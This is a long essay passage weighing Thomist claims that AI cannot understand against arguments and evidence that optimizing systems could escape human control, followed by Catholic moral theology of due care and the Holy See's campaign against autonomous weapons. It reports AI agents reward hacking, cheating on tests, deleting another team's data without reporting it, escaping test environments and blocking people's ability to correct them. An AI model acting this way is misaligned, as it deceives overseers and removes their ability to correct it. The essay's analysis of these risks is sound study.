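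If a model does have lasting tendencies of this kind, a minor remark by Aquinas becomes important. An objector in *Question Twenty-Two* notes that all things are said to seek peace as well as the good, and asks how they can naturally tend to both. Aquinas answers that peace implies the removal of obstacles, and that whatever desires something also desires "the removal of obstacles to it", by the same tendency. He means all things, including those that know nothing. A Thomist may refuse to extend the remark to artefacts. One who does extend it should expect a system that tends towards some result to tend also towards removing obstacles to that result, sometimes including the person trying to switch it off.

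## Whether optimization without understanding can be catastrophic

To argue that people could lose control of AI, computer scientists need only describe what a system does. They don't have to attribute a nature, a desire or a thought to it, or rely on Aquinas's remark about obstacles.

### The argument in terms of behaviour

Optimization is a search among possible actions for those that score highest on some measure. In those terms, the argument has four premises:

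1. A system searches for actions that score highly on some measure.
2. The measure sometimes differs from what people want.
3. Where the two differ, some high-scoring actions remove obstacles to a high score, and people's ability to correct the system may be one of those obstacles.
4. A more powerful search finds such actions more often.

If the premises are true, then other things being equal, a more powerful system will more often stop people from correcting it. How much harm follows depends on what the system can reach and how quickly people can recover.

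No premise mentions an intellect or a will. Something similar to "search" happens without a mind when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, though the word may suggest a mental act. Random mutations produce many slightly different bacteria, the drug kills most of them, and any that resist it multiply. After enough generations the drug stops working, and people die of infections that doctors used to cure. No bacterium understood the drug or wished anyone harm. A Thomist can point out that bacteria are alive and computers are not, but the explanation of resistance uses only variation and survival.

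AI developers train models by a comparable process called reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe how a behaviour spreads. In each round of training, its weight changes by

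Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how far those attempts score above the average, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Suppose two shortcuts raise the score equally, but one appears in 10 per cent of attempts and the other in 1 per cent. The common one gains ten times as much weight per round. The developers found that they could predict how behaviours would change more accurately by combining how common each one was at the start with how much it raised the score. They did not need to know whether the model understood anything.

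The second premise is the least controversial. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy explain that the scores people give to AI systems often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. A school that wants educated children, for example, may reward high exam marks. A Thomist will recognise the mistake of treating a means as an end, since Aquinas builds his account of the will on the difference between the two.

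Either of two kinds of search can make the first premise true. Training is a search for model settings that score well. The finished model may also search, by trying several plans for a task and keeping the one that works best. A commenter on *Models don't get reward* warns against assuming that trained models are "trying" to maximise anything, and adds that if they are, what they maximise may not be the score used in training. The model's own search is more worrying, because it may find actions that never occurred in training.

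Researchers often describe these systems with mental words such as "motivation", usually as shorthand. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses the word mostly for internal features that shape a model's output and does not attribute "felt desires" to models.

### A scheduler and its outage recorder

Suppose an electricity company uses a program to schedule maintenance. The company wants fewer outages, so it scores each plan by the number of outages that an automatic recorder would log over the following month. Without any repairs the recorder would log 10, and a good set of repairs would cut that to 3. But the schedule also covers the recorder, and a plan that takes it out of service would leave the log empty even though the outages continued.

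| Plan | Recorded outages | Real outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Make the repairs | 3 | 3 |
| Disable the recorder | 0 | 10 |

The program ranks the third plan first because 0 is less than 3. It can compare those numbers without a concept of electricity or deception.

Whether the program finds that plan depends on how many plans it looks at. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible plans disables the recorder, and the program generates plans at random and keeps the best. The chance that a search of *n* plans includes at least one that disables the recorder is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1 per cent for 10 plans, 63 per cent for 1,000, and more than 99.9 per cent for 10,000.

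Suppose also that the repairs are so obvious that any ten plans include them. A company with the weaker program, which examines 10 plans, will then average about 3.1 real outages a month. A company with the stronger program, which examines 10,000, will average about 10, but its records will look much better.

Human oversight reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Suppose an engineer checks the recorder every week and switches it back on if it is off. A plan that only disables the recorder now hides about a week of outages, so the log shows roughly 8 for the month, and the program goes back to recommending repairs. But suppose that one plan in a million also happens to prevent the engineer from restoring the recorder. Blocking the engineer lowers the score, just as repairing a broken cable does, and the plan scores 0 again. A search of 10,000 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of including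 such a plan, while a search of 10 million almost certainly will.

A real trained model tends to produce plans like those that people write or that training rewarded, rather than picking plans at random, so it might propose disabling the recorder far more or far less often than one time in 1,000. The company could also notice that customers were reporting outages missing from the log, and change the score. The example shows that the premises can all be true of a program that nobody would suspect of thinking, but only tests can show how often real systems behave this way.

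### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score without doing the job the score was supposed to measure. In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told AI models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88 per cent of its runs and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. The models had only been told to win, but anyone who understands chess knows that altering the position in a file does not count as winning.

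In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such behaviour. The tracker lists reward hacking as a loss-of-control risk and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

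Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent met the request as worded, much like the cost-cutting agent that cancelled its owner's account.

On the Thomist view, none of these models has an intellect, yet the worst cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Knowing that neither understands its work would not help a company choose between them.

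The results also complicate the fourth premise. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least, so more capable systems do not always cheat more, and developers can probably do a good deal to prevent cheating. But an agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time would still cheat about 80 times in 10,000 similar runs, and the damage would depend on what it had access to.

Every frontier model tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had specifically prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted as cheating any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the scope of the task. Another AI model reviewed the records and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. AISI warned that the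 consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated.

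Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A person who did that might have failed to understand why the reviewer had rejected it. A Thomist can say that the agents understood nothing, and that this is why the label had so little effect. If so, their lack of understanding makes them harder to correct.

These were all tests, and most of the cheats did little damage. But as Reuters reported in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

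### Whether training teaches models to pursue the score

An agent that cheats on a coding test may have learned a trick that works only on coding tests. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a more general tendency called reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's output. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what the developers want.

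The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy would keep its promise more often than the second if the model followed the leadership, and less often if it followed the grader.

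Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time when they said that it rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

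The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data showing that a grader would reward an even number, and the model answered 4.

The researchers measured how differently two copies of the model behaved after training on different texts, so the experiment does not depend on saying that a model has "beliefs" about its grader, a claim to which a Thomist will object. Its empirical limits are more serious. The o3 versions had not yet had the safety training that models receive before release. The researchers also suspect that the texts made honesty more prominent for both copies, which would have affected how often each broke its promise.

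Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who writes as vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 possible exploits. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used did not generalize the habit from one problem to another. But *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained in four kinds of flawed environment often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

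The variety of the training may explain some of the difference. A trick for one kind of problem helps only with that kind, but a model that works out what the grader will reward can score well on almost any problem. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely. This would fit a stronger effect in large commercial training runs than in small academic ones, but nobody has yet shown that it explains these results.

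### Whether planning requires a grasp of universals

A Thomist can accept that machines cheat on tests and still doubt that they could ever outmanoeuvre people in the wider world. Taking control from people who were trying to prevent it would mean dealing with one unfamiliar situation after another. A general can plan a battle in a valley he has never seen because he recognises an ambush or a siege, and to recognise one he must know what it is. On this objection, a machine without universals can rely only on resemblance to past cases, which will sooner or later mislead it.

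Some evidence fits this view. The agent that went to the coin's old location had apparently learned something that matched the coin only in training, so it failed when the coin moved. A system that does well on familiar tasks may not do well on new ones.

But a device can respond to what many things have in common without grasping a universal. A vending machine has no concept of money, yet it accepts coins minted years after it was made because they have the same size and weight as the old ones. Its makers found physical properties that reliably identify coins, and the machine works as long as those properties continue to do so. On Feser's account, computers handle symbols in much the same way. The important question is how many situations a trained system can handle this way, and no answer follows from the theory of universals.

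Vaid's experiments provide a small piece of evidence that agents can do more than repeat a stored answer, though the behaviour they showed is far from military strategy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when they moved to a new problem with no record of teammates' work, and so no cheat to copy, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

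### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Mathematics is a better test of the objection, because a mathematician has to reason about every member of an infinite class. In November 2026 AI systems produced computer-checkable formal proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of calculation that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979.

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* explains the conjecture with two formulas for square tables of numbers. To find the permanent of a table, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the numbers, and adds up the products for every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*.

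A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such products. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but they have never found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no small circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute it. No list of failed shortcuts could prove this, because a proof must cover every possible circuit for tables of every size.

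An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. In *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), Faisal describes a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. OpenAI released its own proof, also with a formal version, about four hours later. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, and Varun Kanade of Oxford said that the more famous problem of P versus NP will still need new methods, according to Zhang Jiaxin's Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

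If a system can prove such a theorem without understanding it, then machines need no understanding for a task that demands the deepest understanding from humans, and there is no reason to assume that planning, persuasion or breaking into computers will be different. If these proofs do require understanding, then some machines understand something, and the denial of AI understanding is false. Either way, people who take comfort from the denial cannot use it to set a limit on what machines might do.

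Thomists will choose the first explanation, and they can do so without contradiction, because the argument from matter allows for any level of performance. But they then cannot argue, as Fowler does, that AI's lack of understanding prevents it from being very dangerous.

A Thomist might take a middle position, that the proofs required understanding but the understanding belonged to human beings. Claude learned from the writings of mathematicians who understood their subject, and people designed the system and the proof checker. Perhaps the order in these proofs comes from human reason, like the order in Aquinas's clocks. This may well be the best Thomist account of AI mathematics. But the people who supplied the understanding did not have this proof, so a machine can use what it learns from people to get results that they could not. Claude has also learned from the writings of generals, swindlers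 and computer security experts, so it might do the same in war, fraud and hacking.

### The best Thomist reply

Thomists can give a better reply by accepting the proofs and asking what made them possible. Valiant posed the problem and people decided it was worth solving, while no machine had any interest in permanents. On this view, a system that can reach almost any goal is harmless until someone gives it a harmful one, so the sensible course is to choose its goals carefully.

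There is evidence that this care works. The large differences in Gray Swan's results suggest that developers' choices matter. OpenAI has reported that using reinforcement learning to encourage a set of beneficial traits improved its models' behaviour more broadly. A Thomist can take this as confirmation that people determine how AI behaves and should accept responsibility for it.

The reply is right that people supply the goals, but the argument from optimization already assumes this. The electricity company chose recorded outages as its score and didn't notice that this was a bad choice. People who choose scores more carefully will make fewer such mistakes, but to be safe they would have to find the remaining ones before a powerful search did.

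The other part of the reply is harder to answer. In formal mathematics, every rule is explicit and a checker can immediately determine whether a proof is correct, so a system can fail a million times with little consequence. A system that tried to take control of a country would have no such checker. The results of a plan might take months to appear, people would react in ways the system had not encountered before, and a single failure could lead them to shut it down. Aquinas similarly thought practical reasoning less certain than mathematics because it deals with particular circumstances, which vary endlessly. Success in formal mathematics is therefore poor evidence that a system could take control of a country.

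This difference is a good reason not to infer from the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that an AI system could run a war. But some activities outside mathematics are also easy to check and repeat. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within seconds, and the attacker can often try again. That may be one reason AI agents became capable of serious attacks on computer systems before they could reliably manage a business. Hospitals, banks and power stations depend on computers, so a system that was good only at such attacks could still do a great deal of harm.

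This part of the reply also has nothing to do with the intellect, since someone who believed that machines think could make the same point about slow and unreliable feedback. A Thomist who relies on that point has an engineering reason for feeling safe, and would have to reconsider if agents began to succeed at long projects while people were trying to stop them.

### What the evidence leaves open about extinction

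None of these experiments measures the probability that AI will cause human extinction. We cannot infer from an agent's cheating in 62.8 per cent of runs how likely it is to try to escape human control. Most of the cheats were shortcuts that saved effort or raised a score. To cause extinction, a system would need to prevent people from correcting it for a long time, act on a very large scale, and defeat efforts by governments and companies to stop it. The argument from optimization gives a reason to think this is possible, but does not establish how likely each step is.

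*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases, gives some idea of how far such incidents are from a catastrophe. In 25 of the cases, an agent both overstepped its authority and behaved deceptively. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable the systems monitoring it, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Some of the incidents were nearly as severe as setting up a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an AI system runs without its operators' permission. But keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down appeared to be "well beyond" the abilities these agents had shown.

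That is a judgement about particular agents, and capabilities have been changing quickly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how systems that pursue high scores might eventually disempower humanity, and calls its analysis "inherently speculative". A Catholic who finds those scenarios far-fetched can fairly ask for better evidence that the later steps would happen. But the claim that the system would not understand what it was doing is not a reason to think any of those steps less likely.

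## How Catholic moral theology weighs disasters nobody intended

A Thomist who accepts that people could lose control of AI may still doubt that the danger deserves much attention, because Thomists judge people largely by what they will, and almost nobody wills this disaster. But Aquinas held some people seriously to blame for deaths that nobody intended.

Suppose the safety team at an AI company tells its director that a new system has perhaps one chance in a thousand of escaping control and killing everyone. She wants to cure diseases and make money, and the thought of those deaths horrifies her. Six more months of testing might reduce the risk, but a competitor would release its own system first.

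### Due care and the excuse of not knowing

In the article after CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, Aquinas asks whether someone who kills by chance is guilty of murder. He answers that chance events as such are not sins, because nobody wills them. But someone who fails to remove a cause of death that he ought to remove is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide". This applies to people doing something they should not be doing and to people doing something lawful "without due care". Aquinas mentions Lamech, a figure in Genesis who, in a Jewish tradition, killed a man he had mistaken for a wild animal. Aquinas considers him guilty because he had not been careful enough.

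If building the system is lawful, the director's guilt depends on how much care she takes. Benanti, who calls building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable, could go further and hold a company that built one guilty of the resulting deaths, however careful it had been.

The director might plead that nobody knew what the system would do. In CCEL's *Whether ignorance causes involuntariness*, Aquinas fully excuses an archer who takes proper precautions but kills a passer-by he did not know was coming. He does not fully excuse a man who prefers not to know so that he will have an excuse, or one who never bothers to learn what he should. In another passage at CCEL, he says the same of people who, because of "stress of work", neglect to find out what they are "bound and able to know". A company that cuts its testing short to beat a competitor fits this description well.

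The words "able to know" do not excuse the director, even if no test would have revealed the danger, because she knows that her knowledge is limited. Perhaps no test would have, since Leo XIV says that even the designers of these systems have a limited understanding of how they work. She is like an archer in thick fog who cannot find out whether anyone is on the road. He is still to blame if he shoots, because he could wait for the fog to lift.

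### The owner of a goring ox

The director's staff have also warned her. In his article on the consequences of actions, Aquinas writes that if a man foresees "that many evils may follow from his action" and goes ahead anyway, his will is worse. Evils he did not foresee also count against him if they follow from the nature of the act and in most cases, but not if they follow "by accident and seldom".

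Riedener, the philosopher who treats extinction as a Thomist question, thinks the exemption for rare consequences must be mistaken. He points out that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if it kills a passer-by only 5 per cent of the time. He thinks the exemption might cover AI because he takes "foreseen" to mean known with certainty, and nobody is certain that AI will cause extinction. But Aquinas writes of evils that *may* follow (*possunt sequi*). On the more natural reading, the director has foreseen the catastrophe, because her own staff described it to her, and its rarity does not excuse her.

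Aquinas discusses a law in Exodus about an ox that habitually gores. If the owner has been warned but fails to shut the ox in, and it kills someone, the owner must die. Aquinas explains that the owner is punishable because the death follows from the nature of the cause and the law supposes that he foresaw it. The owner is not excused by the ox's lack of intellect and will in Aquinas's sense.

AI companies have also had a warning, the break-ins of July 2026. The comparison is imperfect because an ox that pushes people can easily kill someone, whereas an agent that breaks into a website may be very far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it.

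A human subordinate could take some of the blame. In the next article, Aquinas considers a servant who acts as his master's instrument, and says that whatever the servant does from his own will is not the master's action. A manager whose employee disobeys can therefore say that the employee did it. The director cannot say this about a machine without a will, though she may share the blame with investors, customers and regulators.

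The catastrophe could also happen even if everyone had taken due care. Nobody would then be guilty, and Aquinas would attribute it to chance. People who look for danger only where they can find a culprit would miss such a case.

### What double effect would require

People cannot be obliged to avoid every act that they foresee might cause harm, or nobody could drive a car. In his article on self-defence, Aquinas says that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". A man who defends himself intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is the unintended effect. His defence is lawful if he uses no more violence than he needs, but a good intention does not justify an act that is "out of proportion to the end". Later theologians built on this to develop the principle of double effect, which sets out when a person may cause harm they do not intend. Interpreters disagree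 about whether Aquinas himself meant to state a general principle.

The director does not intend the catastrophe, and it is not her means of curing anyone. She must still show that the benefits are in proportion to the risk and that she has no safer way to obtain them. If she could get most of the same cures after six months of testing, or from a less capable system designed only for biology, releasing this system now is like using more force than self-defence requires. Riedener argues that precautions against extinction would reduce the benefits of new technology only slightly. He compares skipping these precautions to speeding over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting.

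Her best answer is that a less careful company will release a more dangerous system whatever she does, so releasing hers first is a kind of defence. This could be true, but she would need evidence that her release would make people safer, for instance by drawing customers away from the other product. Her competitor's recklessness is not enough, because the competitor may be saying the same about her, and each company could then use the other's haste to justify its own.

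Weiss (2017) interprets Aquinas more strictly, as holding that it is unlawful to cause the death of innocent people "in a foreseen or foreseeable manner", even without intending it. Weiss is writing about war, but his interpretation would matter here because the article on self-defence concerns an attacker, and the victims of an AI catastrophe would have attacked nobody. Under this interpretation, the director could not appeal to double effect. It is hard, however, to say how likely a death must be before it counts as foreseeable. If one chance in a million is enough, doctors could not give a vaccine that very occasionally kills.

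### Foresight, circumspection and caution

Thomists leave questions of degree to prudence, the virtue of reasoning well about what to do. Aquinas calls foresight its principal part, because prudence arranges present things for the sake of a distant end. He adds circumspection because something good in itself can become a bad means in particular circumstances. Signs of love usually help to win a person's love, for example, but not if the person is proud or suspects flattery. Giving an AI agent internet access may likewise be a sensible way to speed up research, but not if the agent has already tried to get round its restrictions.

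Aquinas also counts caution as a part of prudence. In CCEL's *Whether caution should be reckoned a part of prudence*, an objector says that nobody can take precautions against every possible evil, so a prudent person would not try. Aquinas replies that reason can grasp the evils that occur often, but not those that occur "rarely and by chance", which are infinite in number. A Thomist could use this reply to argue for giving loss of control a low priority, since AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind and people can imagine any number of other catastrophes.

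But Aquinas has in mind surprises that nobody can specify beforehand. Loss of control is a particular danger that researchers have described, and they can study some of its causes by experiment. Even a rare disaster can be specified beforehand, as when engineers design a dam for a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

Aquinas adds that a prudent person can prepare even for surprises "so as to suffer less harm". An AI company can keep backups, for example, and limit what its agents can access. Measures that only reduce harm would be useless if everyone died, so the company would have to prevent extinction.

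### What extinction would destroy

Riedener gives three Thomist reasons why it would be very wrong for humanity to cause its own extinction. First, humanity as a whole has a duty to continue, though individuals may remain celibate. This duty comes from the natural inclination to have children, which Green also cites. Second, people who died out because they could not control their own technology would have overestimated their power. That is a form of pride, which Aquinas considers the gravest sin. Third, human beings are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, because only they have an intellect. If they died out, the physical world would lose its most valuable part.

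Riedener confines his argument to cases in which no other intelligence replaces humanity. He leaves open whether the universe might be more valuable if "a more perfect form of reason" took our place. For a Thomist who denies that AI can understand, machines that outlived us could not be such a replacement, because they would have no reason at all. The denial that reassures some Catholics about AI therefore implies that more would be lost if machines replaced us.

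Riedener also argues that avoiding extinction is a duty not to do harm, like the duty not to kill, rather than a form of charity. He concludes that nobody may weigh it against good works such as helping the poor. This seems too strong, because deciding what counts as due care already involves weighing. Drivers, for example, need not travel at walking pace, although it would be safer. Riedener treats humanity as a single agent, which makes it hard to say what any one person must give up. The duty of care falls most clearly on people like the director, who would create the risk. A charity that feeds the hungry and does nothing about AI is not careless in the same way.

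### Multiplying a small chance by a vast loss

Many people who worry about extinction argue from expected value, which multiplies how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. One chance in a thousand of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The numbers become much larger if one counts people who have not been born. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people at a time living for a hundred years each, which makes 10¹⁷ lives. A standard utilitarian would then value even a millionth of a percentage point of extra probability that humanity survives as highly as saving a billion lives:

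10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁹

By this reasoning, a highly speculative precaution against extinction could be more important than relieving any famine.

Paul Scherz, a lead author on the Vatican research group's books on AI, criticises quantified risk as a guide to action in *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022). According to Law & Liberty's *Analyzing Anxiety*, a review of the book, he traces the practice to Pascal's seventeenth-century work on probability. In his account, calculating risks has since become something responsible people must do. They come to see life as a series of branching choices and torment themselves about the branches they did not take, while experts manage them as members of a predictable population. Scherz thinks that relying too heavily on these calculations treats people as objects and is undemocratic because most people cannot follow the models. He recommends complementing the calculations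 with Thomist prudence, which starts by asking what a decision is for. The bookseller BookCurl's description of *Tomorrow's Troubles* adds his objections that people seek stability through their own efforts instead of relying on God, and that predictive models ignore individual reason and free will.

The objection about anxiety mostly concerns people's worries about their own security, such as whether they will have the retirement they want. But the director would be putting other people at risk, and even someone who has stopped worrying about the future must check the brakes before driving a school bus.

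Scherz's objection about free will applies to predictions of what companies and governments will do, but not to measurements of how often an AI system cheats, since the system has no free will if Thomists are right. Any estimate of the chance of extinction must include predictions about companies and governments, so the safety team's "one in a thousand" is partly a guess about human choices, and the director should not treat it as a measurement. The complaint that the models are undemocratic also applies to her, since she and her specialists would be deciding how much risk everyone else must accept.

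Scherz's argument does lower the priority of extinction in one kind of case, because a Thomist who accepts it has little reason to support a precaution justified only by a minute probability multiplied by 10¹⁷ lives. But if the chance is one in a thousand, or one in ten, as the Catholic writer Carlo Martinucci estimates for an AI catastrophe, the director should not release the system without further tests, even if nobody counts future generations. The case against release then depends on her duty of care. Judging proportion still requires a rough estimate of how likely the harm is, and Scherz leaves room for such estimates.

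### Precaution and a slower pace

The Church also has guidance for decisions that cannot wait for settled science, although it wrote this guidance about health and the environment. The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* (2006, para. 469), in a passage reproduced in *On Safeguarding the Environment*, says that when data are scarce or contradictory, it "may" be appropriate for authorities to use the precautionary principle, which involves "certain guidelines" rather than rules. Under these guidelines, authorities should make temporary decisions, revise them as facts emerge, and keep them in proportion to measures against other risks. They should also compare the risks and benefits of every option, including doing nothing. The director could quote this requirement in her favour, because a fair comparison must include patients who would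 die while waiting for a cure.

Francis is more demanding in paragraph 186 of *Laudato Si'*. He says that if "objective information suggests that serious and irreversible damage may result", people should halt or modify a project even without indisputable proof. Those who want to go ahead must then demonstrate that the project will not cause serious harm to the environment "or to those who inhabit it". He still calls for comparing risks and benefits, and says he does not oppose all innovation.

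Applying paragraph 186 to AI is an argument by analogy, but the analogy is close. Francis says the principle protects vulnerable people who have limited means to gather evidence themselves, and members of the public cannot test a company's unreleased system. He requires objective information, which excludes imaginary dangers but, after the July break-ins, probably does not exclude loss of control. By analogy, the director would have to show that her system was safe, much as Benanti demands of anyone who wants to build superintelligence. She might not have to abandon it, since Francis also allows a project to go ahead if it is modified.

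Leo XIV writes about AI directly in paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he defends slower adoption as responsible care for humanity. If hospitals and courts adopted AI more slowly, they would have more time to notice which decisions they were handing over, so his advice helps against passive loss of control. It offers less protection against a system that escapes during testing, before anyone has adopted it, as OpenAI's did. To prevent that, companies would have to slow or change development, and Francis's rule about halting or modifying a project applies more directly there.

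## The Holy See's campaign against autonomous weapons as a test case

Autonomous weapons are AI systems that select and strike targets without direct human intervention. The Holy See, the Church's central government, first raised the subject at the UN in Geneva in 2013 and has since asked for a ban. Its diplomats say these weapons are alarming partly because they cannot understand what they do. The campaign is therefore a useful test of the charge that denying machine thought makes people complacent about machines.

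### Why a machine may not decide to kill

Most of the campaign has taken place at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi represented the Holy See there. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), he spoke mostly about remotely piloted drones, but he called the inability of automated systems to make moral judgments over life and death "most critical". The member states agreed that year to start discussing autonomous weapons.

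Tomasi made the full argument at their first expert meeting in May 2014. Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) gives the text, from which one can reconstruct five steps:

1. Whoever kills in war must judge the particular case, for instance whether this person is a combatant and whether the harm to bystanders is out of proportion to the military gain.
2. That judgment is a moral one, and it calls for human qualities such as compassion and insight.
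3. No machine has those qualities, and nobody can program them into one.
4. So when a weapon selects its own target, someone dies without anyone having made the judgment.
5. So people may not delegate the decision to a machine.

Step 3 applies the denial of understanding to war. Some Catholic writers infer from this denial that machines are harmless in themselves. Tomasi instead concludes from it that people must not trust a machine with a decision that requires understanding.

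Tomasi also mentioned a proposal to equip weapons with an "ethical governor", software that would keep them within the laws of war. He said this would not be sufficient "even if possible", because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision. Like Feser's argument about simulated intelligence, this one does not depend on how well machines perform. Tomasi also argued that telling combatants from civilians in the heat of battle is too complex to reduce to programming, but this argument is weaker because better software might one day overcome the difficulty.

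In an April 2015 speech that Vatican Radio (2015) published, he connected the argument with Aquinas. He said that a tradition from Aristotle and Aquinas defines prudence as the virtue that applies universal knowledge to particular situations, and that such judgments are hard to translate into algorithms. A longer paper from his mission, the Holy See's diplomatic office in Geneva, adds that people sometimes have to break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. The paper asks how anyone could program a system to break its own rules.

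Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear or revenge, and that machines feel neither. The mission answers in its paper that a well-trained soldier who is sensitive to human values can make war less barbaric. But this compares the machine with a good soldier, and armies also contain bad ones. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than real armies do, the Holy See would have to hold that a person must decide even if more people die. Tomasi comes close to saying this with the words "even if possible".

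His 2014 argument also leaves open how specific the judgment must be. An artillery officer who shells a barracks has judged the target but not each person inside. A commander who sends a weapon to destroy any tank it finds within one square kilometre in the next hour might claim to have judged the target in the same way.

### Authorization and capacity

Diplomats and campaigners often say that weapons must stay under "meaningful human control". Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, explains that his organisation, Article 36, coined the phrase and that others have since used it in different ways. Two of its possible meanings matter here: control as authorization, where a person made the decision, and control as capacity, where a person could stop the system.

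A weapon can be under one kind of control without the other. An officer who orders a missile launch has authorized the strike, but if nobody can recall the missile, she can no longer stop it, just as Aquinas's archer cannot stop an arrow he has released. If she instead watches a drone that picks its own targets, she may be able to call it back by pressing a button, but she did not choose the person it is about to kill.

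Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean losing the ability to stop a system. Someone who cares only about whether a person authorized a strike might accept the missile and reject the drone, even though a person can still stop only the drone.

### What the diplomats in Geneva meant by control

Tomasi's statements of 2013 and May 2014 are about authorization. He insisted that people must stay in the loop "over decisions regarding life and death" and warned of an "accountability vacuum" if they did not. In his November *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, Tomasi (2014) asked for the talks to continue and repeated that automation could dehumanize war, but he did not discuss control in either sense.

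His speech of April 2015 instead treated control as a capacity. He asked whether people may use machines whose behaviour they cannot entirely predict, and warned that people who delegate powers to machines might become "the slaves of their own inventions". The ban he proposed was mainly about weapons that combine the ability to kill with a possible loss of effective human control, rather than about autonomy itself.

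The mission's longer paper is among the documents that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi collected in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (2017). It says that using a weapon whose behaviour people cannot completely control is "fundamentally immoral". It also describes research on machines that could leave their assigned area or task "of their own accord". A strict Thomist might object to that phrase, but the paper also says that nobody can truly call a technological device responsible, so the phrase was not meant to attribute a will to the machines.

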